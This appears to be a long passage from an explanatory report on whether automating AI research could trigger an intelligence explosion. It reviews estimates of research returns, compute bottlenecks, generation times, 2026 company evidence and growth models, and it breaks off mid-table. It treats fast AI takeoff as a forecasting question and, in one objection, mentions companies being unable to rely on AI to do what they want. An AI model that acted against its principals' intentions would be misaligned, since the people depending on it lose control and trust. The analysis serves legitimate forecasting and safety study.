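Researchers estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by the past growth rate of research effort. This works if efficiency has grown steadily, because the boost from increasing effort must then have exactly offset the increasing difficulty of research. Eth and Davidson collect estimates for several fields, most of them by Epoch AI.

| Field | Estimate of r |
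|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure is a median improvement of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, which is a very rough measure of research on algorithms. For image recognition, Epoch AI counts the people who published papers on the subject, which doesn't account for how good they were or how much computing power they had. The estimate also concerns the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the feedback equation uses the computing power needed to run one.

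Eth and Davidson raise their estimate of r for two reasons. Developers improve models after training, for example by giving them better tools, and these gains multiply those from better training. Measures of efficiency also largely miss new abilities. Eth and Davidson suggest each factor might double r, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4 before they consider hardware. These doublings are judgements, and they matter a great deal because several of the measured values are close to 1.

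A later analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill gives central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), 22 researchers calculate that progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed it. They include Eth, Davidson and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, so their paper is not an independent check on the earlier work.

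Language models are the systems that matter most here, but the growth of their software efficiency is particularly uncertain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that both efficiency and research effort triple each year, which makes r exactly 1. They also list other published estimates of efficiency growth. If research effort still triples each year, those estimates imply the following:

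| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pre-training, small models) | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold (pre-training, largest models) | 0.83 |
| 3-fold (pre-training) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all software) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all software) | 2.1 |

Choosing a different estimate is therefore enough to change the forecast from a slowdown to an explosion. Research effort is also uncertain, because AI companies don't publish how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AIs that do research.

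### Experiments need hardware

All these estimates come from a period when computing power was growing quickly. Researchers use much of that power to test ideas. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not lead directly to a released model. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers would grow greatly while the hardware for their experiments stayed roughly the same.

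If progress at fixed compute were half as fast for the same research effort, r would halve. An estimate of 1.4 would fall to 0.7, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

The difference between small and large models in the table above points to a related problem. Many software improvements help large models much more than small ones, so part of what looks like progress in software depends on having more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which a model's capability is

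min(A, T) × T,

where T is the computing power used for training and A again stands for the quality of the software. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to a million changes nothing, because the developer lacks the hardware to take advantage of it. Raising both to 1,000 increases capability a hundredfold. However, researchers may have found so many improvements of this kind because they expected to have more hardware each year. With a fixed stock, they might look for different ones.

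Eth and Davidson offer several replies to the hardware objection:

- Better software makes experiments cheaper. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale.
- Small experiments can predict large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.
- With plenty of AI labour, a company could check each experiment for mistakes, choose the most informative ones and stop a run as soon as its result was clear.
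- Research could shift to methods that need little computing, such as improving a model's instructions and tools.

The first reply fails if experiments have to grow along with the best models. Eth and Davidson accept this in a footnote, where they imagine a leading model so large that researchers would learn little about it from tests at GPT-3's scale. The second reply works better for smooth trends, such as the loss in pre-training, than for entirely new methods. The last two replies are plausible, but no one has tested them at close to the necessary scale. To allow for the fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lower their range for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2. The new range includes values above and below 1, so it leaves open whether progress would speed up or slow down.

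Economists can study the same question with company data by estimating the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose research depends equally on the two, and labour increases a thousandfold while computing power stays fixed. With an elasticity of 2, research output rises about 270-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it only doubles, because almost all the researchers are waiting for experiments to run.

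The real elasticity is unknown. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two models to data they had assembled on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the basic model, computing power and labour were substitutes, so AI researchers could make up for a shortage of hardware. In the other model, which accounted for the growing size of the leading systems, the two inputs were complements, so a shortage of either would hold back research.

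The data cover only four companies over about a decade, and all four increased staff and hardware together. The two models also closely match the two sides of the dispute over small experiments. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. They conclude that the limited data rule out a software intelligence explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether they must. An AI company could find out more by giving randomly chosen teams extra researchers or computing power and comparing the results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that varies the amount of AI labour.

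### More researchers or better ones

The feedback equation also assumes that enough weak researchers are equivalent to a few strong ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's alternative divides research into tasks and distinguishes improvements in efficiency, which let the same chips do more work on tasks AI can already do, from improvements in capability, which let AI do new tasks.

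An explosion needs improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI labour becomes abundant on some tasks, but people still have to do the others, which holds research back. The company would have to spread the same computing power over more tasks if only capability improved. Each kind of improvement therefore has its own returns ratio, and the lower ratio eventually determines whether progress accelerates.

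The tasks left to people set a ceiling on research. Let α be the share of tasks that AI can do and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Even with unlimited AI labour, research capacity can be at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the human staff could manage alone. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61. The ceiling is then about 6 when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 when it can do 90%. The last few tasks matter enormously, but a company doesn't have to automate all of them before progress can accelerate.

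Tadepalli estimates the returns ratio at 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and at 3.45 for capability, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The capability estimate relies on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that AI can complete. As these horizons lengthen, AI can do a larger share of research tasks, at a rate that depends on how many very long tasks research contains. An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations that varied all the inputs. The rate was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth in efficiency and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

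The 49% figure depends on the assumption that time horizons on software tasks reflect ability at research, including the choice of what to work on. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training. Including it would probably lower the figure.

Uneven automation could also produce a spurt of progress that soon ends. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI cuts the computing power that process needs by a factor of a thousand, the total still falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can quickly check its results, such as in making existing programs run faster. But a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can get at most twice as fast.

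### Generation time

When r is above 1, the doublings in the feedback equation get shorter so quickly that an infinite number of them fit into a finite time, and the curve approaches a vertical line, or asymptote. If λ is 0.6, β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a month, the asymptote comes after about 15 months. The equation can be useful even if software never becomes infinitely efficient, since it may describe growth well until some limit intervenes.

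*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can be faster than exponential without approaching a vertical asymptote. One example is dA/dt = A ln A. If A starts at 2, it reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 170 after two and 1.1 million after three. A grows by a larger factor in each unit of time but is finite at every date. In the standard equation, by contrast, all faster-than-exponential growth leads to a vertical asymptote.

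This kind of growth seems less like a mathematical curiosity once we account for the time it takes to put improvements to use. The feedback equation assumes that each discovery immediately helps with the next, but a developer first has to build it into a new model or tool. Generation time is the time it takes to complete this loop once, from one discovery to the next.

Suppose a developer produces a new model every three months, and the first four multiply software efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16 in turn. Efficiency rises about 1,000-fold in a year and, if the pattern continues, 69 billion-fold in two. Yet there is no vertical asymptote, because only a finite number of models can appear before any given date and each improves efficiency by a finite amount.

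If each model doubles efficiency but takes half as long to produce as the last, the generations take 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on. An infinite number of them fit into six months, so even if each generation added only a fixed amount of efficiency, there would be an asymptote. Ord proves that an asymptote occurs only if capability can grow without limit and generation times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite. If generation times fall only to a half, a third, a quarter of the first and so on, their sum is infinite, and there is no asymptote however large the improvements.

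Training is the most obvious obstacle to short generations. Chan and colleagues report that large training runs can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If software became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could train a model with ten times as much effective computing in a third of the time. If the first run took two months and each later run took 75% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. If each took 90% as long, they would fit into 20 months. Using another toy model, Davidson estimated that retraining would make the path to superhuman AI one to three times as long.

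These totals assume that training time can keep falling forever. If it started at two months and fell by 25% with each generation but could never go below two weeks, a developer would complete about 16 generations in the first year, compared with six if every run took two months. The pace of new generations would stop rising after about six months. Developers can avoid full retraining by improving a model's tools or training it further, which might take days or even seconds. Ord doubts that such quick changes would produce much progress without a better underlying model.

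Ord considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would have four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at the familiar pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation time falls, so growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. Generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
4. Capability approaches a limit, and growth levels off.

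The limit might be far above human ability or not very far above it. It could come from the available chips, the data or the type of algorithm, so different intelligence explosions could end at different levels.

Growth without an asymptote could still be dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, a decade of progress would happen every year. This would be a fast takeoff if a decade of human research is enough to go from human-level AI to far beyond it. An r below 1 is therefore only partly reassuring.

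An explosion might also be hard to recognise while it is happening. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the research loop with a reproduction number, like Fermi's k for neutrons. When this number is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow over successive development cycles. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be rapid for other reasons while the number is still below 1. In the example with an r of 1.2, efficiency must double ten times before the rate of progress doubles. Estimates of efficiency growth that differ several-fold would not reveal such a change early on. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can establish whether growth is heading for an asymptote, since that depends on what happens later.

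### What AI companies and outside researchers found in 2026

Most of the evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from the companies that sell AI. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude completed about 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision early in 2026, and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. The company also says that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits at the start of 2025, and that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024.

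Anthropic has nevertheless reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress that it could attribute to AI. A company can hand over a quarter of its research work to AI without doubling its pace. If AI could do exactly 26% of research tasks, Tadepalli's formula would limit research capacity to about 2.2 times its former level, even with unlimited AI labour. If extra work on some tasks couldn't make up at all for a shortage of work on others, the limit would be 1.35 times. Duplicated work would reduce the effect on progress further. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic's index doesn't measure quite the same share as the formula.

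OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". The company means a system that can, under human direction, carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Such a system makes the staff more productive, but people still choose what to research. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's tests of debugging research code that experienced researchers can pass in hours or days.

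According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic assessed research judgement by comparing the decisions that Claude and human researchers made during AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. The comparison covers single decisions, so it is only weak evidence about whether a model could set the direction of a research programme for a year.

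Outside evidence gives a more mixed picture:

- In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. METR is independent of the AI companies, but these are still the workers' own estimates.
- An earlier METR study measured the work of experienced open-source programmers and found that AI slowed them down. It tested tools from early 2025, which were much weaker than today's.
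- An automated system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference.
- Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra's account of four attempts at autonomous research found weaknesses both in choosing ideas and in carrying them out.

Cunningham and colleagues turn the question into a test that companies could apply to each new model. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Past data suggest that gaining one point on the index requires roughly 15% more software efficiency. If r is 1, that efficiency gain requires about 15% more cumulative research effort. In that case, progress sustains itself only if each point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

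They then estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold. Research would have had to become more than nine times as productive to reach it.

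Even the 9% is probably too high, partly because people may overestimate how much AI helps them. The fourfold figure also covers only the work of staff, and research depends on computing power too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour also accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

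But the threshold depends on r. If software efficiency is growing tenfold a year, the highest estimate, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would exceed it. The calculation also averages over about a year and a half, and the benefit of each point has probably been rising. A recent model that can take over whole projects may add much more than an earlier one that only completed lines of code. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining but could become so in the near future.

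OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently finds their work valuable. But this also means that research effort is growing faster than before, so faster progress would not by itself show that returns to research are high.

### Forecasts

Eth and Davidson put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60%, assuming that AI can already do all AI research, hardware stays fixed and nobody deliberately slows things down. Tadepalli's estimate of 49% is close but not strictly comparable. It comes from a model that doesn't assume full automation, and it is the probability that progress would eventually accelerate without end, which could take much longer than a year.

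Forecasters whom METR surveyed in August 2025 were more cautious about the near future. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective computing power, which combines hardware and software efficiency, would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, gave it an 8% chance. These forecasts predate most of the automation that companies reported in 2026.

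Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues, including Clark, cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can do research projects lasting months by the middle of that year. These forecasts concern automation rather than acceleration, since an AI could build its successor without any human help and still take longer with each generation.

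## What abundant AI labour does in models of economic growth

However fast AI software improves, world output rises only when people use the software to produce more. Intelligence could raise output by adding workers, by making workers more capable or by speeding up invention. A standard formula for output helps keep these apart:

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Y is output, K is capital such as machines, buildings and computers, and L is labour. A is productivity, or how much output the economy produces from given amounts of capital and labour.

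- More workers raise L. Twice as much labour with the same capital produces 1.6 times as much, and doubling both doubles output.
- Economists usually treat smarter workers as more labour, so a bookkeeper who does the work of two counts as two. This works badly if one excellent researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones could.
- Faster invention makes A grow faster. Every firm can use a new method at once, so doubling A doubles output with the same people and machines.

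A one-time increase in labour raises output, but growth then returns to its old rate. Faster invention raises the growth rate for as long as it lasts. Copies of an AI that learn ordinary jobs add to the labour supply, while copies that do research might also speed up invention.

### Labour that output can buy

An economy can use part of its output to build more machines, but at present it can't use output to produce more workers. Economists therefore call capital an accumulable input and labour a non-accumulable one. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) argues that labour, capital and technology were all accumulable for most of the last 10,000 years. More food supported more people, who had more ideas, which led to more food, and growth sped up. This feedback loop stopped when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer.

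World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, which doubles it every 20 to 30 years. Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) defines "explosive growth" as 30% a year, which doubles output every two to three years. That is well above the 19% at which Christiano's slow takeoff begins, but well below the 100% needed to double output within one year.

If AI can do people's jobs, firms can once again accumulate labour, by buying chips and electricity. The effect on growth builds up in steps.

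1. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, start from a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira in which either people or machines do each task. If machines do a share α of the tasks, output is A × K^α × L^(1−α).
2. Extra output pays for more machines, which produce more output. If A grows at a rate g, output per person eventually grows at g/(1 − α). With g at 1%, that is 1.5% a year when machines do a third of the tasks and 10% when they do nine-tenths.
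3. When machines can do every task, output is simply A × K. Twice as many machines produce twice as much, so the economy can keep growing by reinvestment even if nobody invents anything.
4. Research then raises A as well. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that the returns ratio for the whole US economy is about 0.32. Doubling research effort therefore eventually raises A by about 25%.
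5. An economy that doubles both its machines and its research effort produces 2.5 times as much. It has more output to invest for each machine than before, so the next doubling takes less time.

A returns ratio of 0.32 is far below the threshold of 1 for a software intelligence explosion, but the threshold is lower here because hardware is no longer fixed. Growth accelerates if the returns ratio plus the returns to scale on all inputs that output can buy is more than 1. If doubling those inputs doubles output, the returns to scale are 1 and the sum is 1.32. Growth would still accelerate if doubling them multiplied output by only 1.61.

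### Growth from cheap workers alone

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an economy with no new inventions, in which firms simply keep buying AI workers and equipment. From figures for US output, employment and capital in 2019, they calculate that yearly growth would be roughly

1,262 × s / c^0.7,

where s is the share of output that the economy invests and c is the cost in dollars of enough computing power to replace one worker. They assume that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and put c at $15,000. An economy that invests 20% of its output, which is ordinary for a Western country, would then grow by 30% a year. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, c is $150,000 and growth is only 6%.

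The $15,000 figure looks too low. It is based on a chip that costs $30,000, uses $30,000 of electricity over three years and runs at 40% of its rated speed. That chip does the work of 1.6 brains, so each worker costs $37,500 over the three years, and $15,000 covers little more than one year. At $37,500, the formula gives growth of 16%, and replacing the chips every three years would use up all of that growth.

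But Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that hardware prices halve about every 2.5 years. After three halvings, growth would be above 40% even with replacement. This assumes that demand doesn't push chip prices back up and that AI workers don't need expensive robots. The argument therefore depends mainly on how much an AI worker costs by the time AI can replace workers in general.

Demand could also limit growth. A larger human population both produces and consumes more, whereas AI workers would have to produce much more for the same number of people. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes explosive growth harder if AI can't speed up research, but they reply that raising everyone to the living standards of the richest people in their country would multiply output many times without new technology.

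### Nine objections and their weights

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | A country that held back would give up enormous gains | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or another input runs short | The economy now uses a small part of what is available | 10–33% |
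| Automation takes many decades | The last tasks bring the largest gains, so growth surges late | 10–33% |
| Companies can't rely on AI to do what they want | People would have to keep a large share of all tasks | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Revisions to past figures show no consistent bias | 10–33% |
| Research becomes harder than expected | Cheap AI workers could be enough without it | 1–10% |
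| People prefer goods and services from other people | This would have to apply to a large part of spending | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | 1–10% |
| Physical limits stop growth | They are too distant to matter this century | 1–10% |

Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not, which they define as 33 to 66%, if AI can do almost all work by then. Their estimate would be lower if they treated the objections as independent. If each of the first five had a 20% chance of being correct and each of the other four had a 5% chance, the probability that all nine fail would be only 27%. They argue that the objections tend to be correlated. For example, an AI that can find a way around one shortage can probably find a way around the next. They report that Davidson put the probability of explosive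 growth at 30%, given sufficiently advanced AI.

Several of the objections depend on how well plentiful AI labour can substitute for whatever remains scarce. In a model where it is a poor substitute, automating most of the economy changes surprisingly little.

### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that sectors with rapid productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Suppose factories become much more productive while nurses still care for the same number of patients. Factories can pay higher wages, so hospitals must raise theirs too, and nursing becomes more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people still want both, more and more workers and spending go to nursing. Growth in the whole economy then approaches the slow growth in nursing. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

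Aghion and colleagues revise Zeira's model to fit the historical record. Zeira's model implies that growth and capital's share of income should both have risen as machines took over tasks during the past 200 years, but both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. In the revised model, tasks are "weak links", so output depends heavily on whichever tasks are in shortest supply. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth can stay constant and capital's share of income can level off at about a third, even as people are left with almost none of the tasks. The few tasks people keep are well paid because they are essential.

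*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, a routine mathematical operation. A computer does this almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that the large gains will come only after AI has taken over the vast majority of such steps.

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between inputs. If one input's price falls by 10% relative to another's, buyers use about 5% more of it relative to the other if the elasticity is 0.5, and about 20% more if it is 2. When the elasticity is below 1, buyers spend a smaller share of their money on an input as it becomes cheaper.

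Suppose output depends equally on cognitive work, C, and everything else, R. Both start at 1. With an elasticity of σ, output is

Y = (0.5 C^ρ + 0.5 R^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

At an elasticity of 1, this becomes the square root of C × R. If AI multiplies cognitive work by 1,000 and leaves everything else unchanged, then at an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.0005 + 0.5), or about 2.

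| Elasticity | Cognitive work × 1,000 | Cognitive work × 1,000,000 | Cognitive work × 1,000, everything else × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold | 13-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold | 20-fold |
| 0.75 | 6-fold | 8-fold | 45-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold | 1,000-fold | 100-fold |
| 2 | 266-fold | 250,000-fold | 303-fold |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the second thousandfold increase in cognitive work adds almost nothing. Cognitive work's share of income also falls from half to about 0.1%, because such work has become so cheap. At an elasticity of 2, that share rises to 97%.

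### Why past data may not settle the elasticity

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, relying on studies of the elasticity between capital and labour. The preferred estimate in one review is 0.3, and two other studies find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu cite another review with a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as upper limits because firms can also respond to high wages by automating tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

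They find further support for an elasticity below 1 in the history of computing. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but in the US private business sector, the share of income paid for computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%.

This is good evidence about computers that could do only some tasks, but weaker evidence about AI that can take over almost any task, because most of these studies measure substitution between capital and labour when machines could not do most of what people did. Even if tasks remain poor substitutes for each other, that no longer restricts growth once machines can do all of them.

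The studies also do not measure substitution between cognitive work and everything else, which the example requires. Finally, the formula keeps the elasticity constant while one input grows a thousandfold, far more than in the data economists used to estimate it.

### Jones and Tonetti's forecasts

Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if part of the economy became infinitely productive. Software accounts for about 2% of US output. If AI did everything that software does now at no cost and nothing else changed, output would rise by 2% at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and by less at 0.3. They put cognitive labour at a third of output. Making it free would raise output by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, by half at 0.5, and to 3.4 times its current level at 0.75.

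These figures assume that the displaced workers stay idle. Erdil and Besiroglu let workers and equipment move to the tasks that AI can't do, which accounts for much of the difference between their results and Jones and Tonetti's. If the freed third of the economy's inputs were equally useful elsewhere, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be almost 80%. But a displaced accountant might be a poor electrician, so the gain would probably fall between that and the figure with idle workers.

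Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which research produces better machines, machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. One version continues the trends of US private business since 1950, during which machines improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. The other version applies the trends of the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points, to the whole economy.

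In the ordinary version, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be without acceleration. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth eventually approaches 19% a year, but this takes far more than a century. In the computer version, growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

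The inputs are less reliable than the results suggest. To measure how fast tasks were automated, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each was automated in various years. They call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their lower bound for the gap in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. They also describe the paper as preliminary.

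*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to the paper, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. It gives Jones and Tonetti's fastest figure for that year as 13%, slightly above the figure in their March version. Its main objection is that automation will come much sooner than they assume. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

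They may differ even more on the speed of automation than on the elasticity. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, growth from automation equals the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, divided by one minus the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's starting rate of 1.7% a year gives growth of about 2.4%. Growth of 30% would require machines to take over 21% of the remaining tasks every year, about twelve times the starting rate. An AI model that learned most jobs within a year or two of deployment could exceed 21%, but no past technology has come close.

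### Why weak links may matter less

One reply is that robots could extend AI's abilities to physical work. At an elasticity of 0.5, multiplying everything other than cognitive work by ten raises the gain from 2-fold to 20-fold (last column of the table above). Another thousandfold increase in cognitive work would raise it far less. AI would therefore add more to the economy by making robots cheap and capable than by only getting better at thinking.

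People also tend to invent ways around whatever is scarce. High prices encourage this, because the most expensive remaining task is the most profitable one to automate. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only improved the machines they already had, productivity in the private business sector would have grown 87% less by 2023. So weak links can hold back an economy at any given time and still be overcome one after another over the decades. But AI might be slow to find substitutes where people want a human being, as in a chess championship.

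Even a single doubling of output would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth if it took ten years. If it took two, growth would be explosive, averaging 41% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much output would rise if AI could do any amount of work on most tasks and the workers and equipment it displaced moved to the remaining ones. If AI could not do a tenth of tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, output would rise 100-fold. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, it would still rise about 27-fold. A 27-fold rise amounts to growth of 39% a year if spread over ten years, but only 7% a year over fifty.

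Most of the gain comes near the end. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and AI takes over one further percentage point of all tasks each year:

- The first 50 years raise output 4-fold, or by 2.8% a year.
- The next 40 raise it another 25-fold, or by 8.4% a year.
- The five years after that raise it 4-fold again, or by 32% a year.

A long period of ordinary growth would therefore not rule out an explosion later. This supports Jones's point that the large gains arrive late, but it also means that extrapolating from the first 50 years would be badly wrong. These figures all assume unlimited AI labour, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most.

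Coey (2025) argues that even if cost disease keeps growth in total output slow, AI could still transform large parts of the economy and raise living standards substantially. In the nursing example, factory goods could become almost free while the official growth rate fell. People would be much better off, but the economy would not be in a fast takeoff by Christiano's measure.

### Automating everything or automating research

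In the 2025 essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, researchers connected with Epoch AI, argue that AI's largest economic effects will come from doing ordinary work. They contend that formal research accounts for only part of past growth, which also came from new equipment, better management and experience in production. They also expect that an AI able to do every part of a researcher's job could do most other jobs too.

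The returns ratio of 0.32 gives this some support. At that ratio, ten times as much research effort would eventually double productivity. Ten times as much labour across the whole economy would raise output 5-fold with the same capital and 10-fold with ten times the capital.

However, expanding research labour takes far fewer workers. Rich countries spend around 3% of output on research, so multiplying research tenfold might take additional workers equal to 27% of the present workforce. If those workers went into ordinary production instead, output would rise by only about 18%. A country with a limited number of AI workers would therefore gain more in the long run by assigning them to research, provided that research is short of labour. If it is short of laboratories and experiments instead, most of that advantage disappears.

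*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) estimates that the number of AI researchers companies could run grows about 25-fold a year, because efficiency improves 10-fold and the hardware for running models grows 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If AI matches the total human research effort and these trends continue, the paper projects at least a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. Mathematics and computer science would advance the most, while drug development and particle physics would advance less because they rely on slow or expensive experiments.

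A century of growth at 2% a year raises income per person about 7-fold. Achieving the same rise in ten years requires growth of about 22% a year. If output keeps pace with technology, even this forecast implies economic growth somewhat below Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold.

The two views differ much more in how quickly AI itself would improve. Chan and colleagues calculated that AI progress could reach ten times its present pace within about a year and a half of full automation, using mostly existing hardware. Broad automation requires people and machines to build the chips and robots first, and even output growing by 30% a year takes 2.6 years to double. Erdil and Besiroglu also accept that AI could take 30 to 40 years to go from noticeably speeding up growth to being able to do every job, though they regard that as the slow extreme.

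## Where intelligence is not the scarce input

The growth models lump together everything that isn't cognitive work, from trucks to building permits. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay on what AI could achieve if all goes well, Amodei looks at these other inputs one by one. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In economics, the marginal return to labour is how much one more worker adds when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei suggests asking about the marginal return to intelligence in the same way, meaning how much being smarter would help with a task and how soon.

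He lists five things that can limit the answer:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- **Unpredictability.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend a forecast by only ten days.
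- **People.** Laws, habits and the need for consent slow many things down. Amodei mentions nuclear power and supersonic flight, which worked technically but had much less impact than they could have had.
- **Physical laws.** No amount of intelligence will send a signal faster than light.

Some of these limits loosen over time. A clever enough AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals, or help build a larger particle accelerator. Amodei therefore expects other inputs to limit what AI can do severely at first, and less as AI finds ways around them.

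Suppose a research project needs ten experiments in a row, each taking three months to run and another three months to analyze and plan the next step, for a total of five years. Even an AI that thought instantly would need two and a half years to run the experiments. But if it chose them so well that it needed only four, the project would take one year, and if it could run those four two at a time, six months. So once thinking is fast, most of the further gain comes from needing fewer rounds of experiments.

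### Software, drugs and factories

The same question gives very different answers in different industries. The times below are rough and vary widely.

| Case | Step | Usual time | What better thinking could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Decide what to build | Days to months | Shorten it, though users often learn what they want by trying a product |
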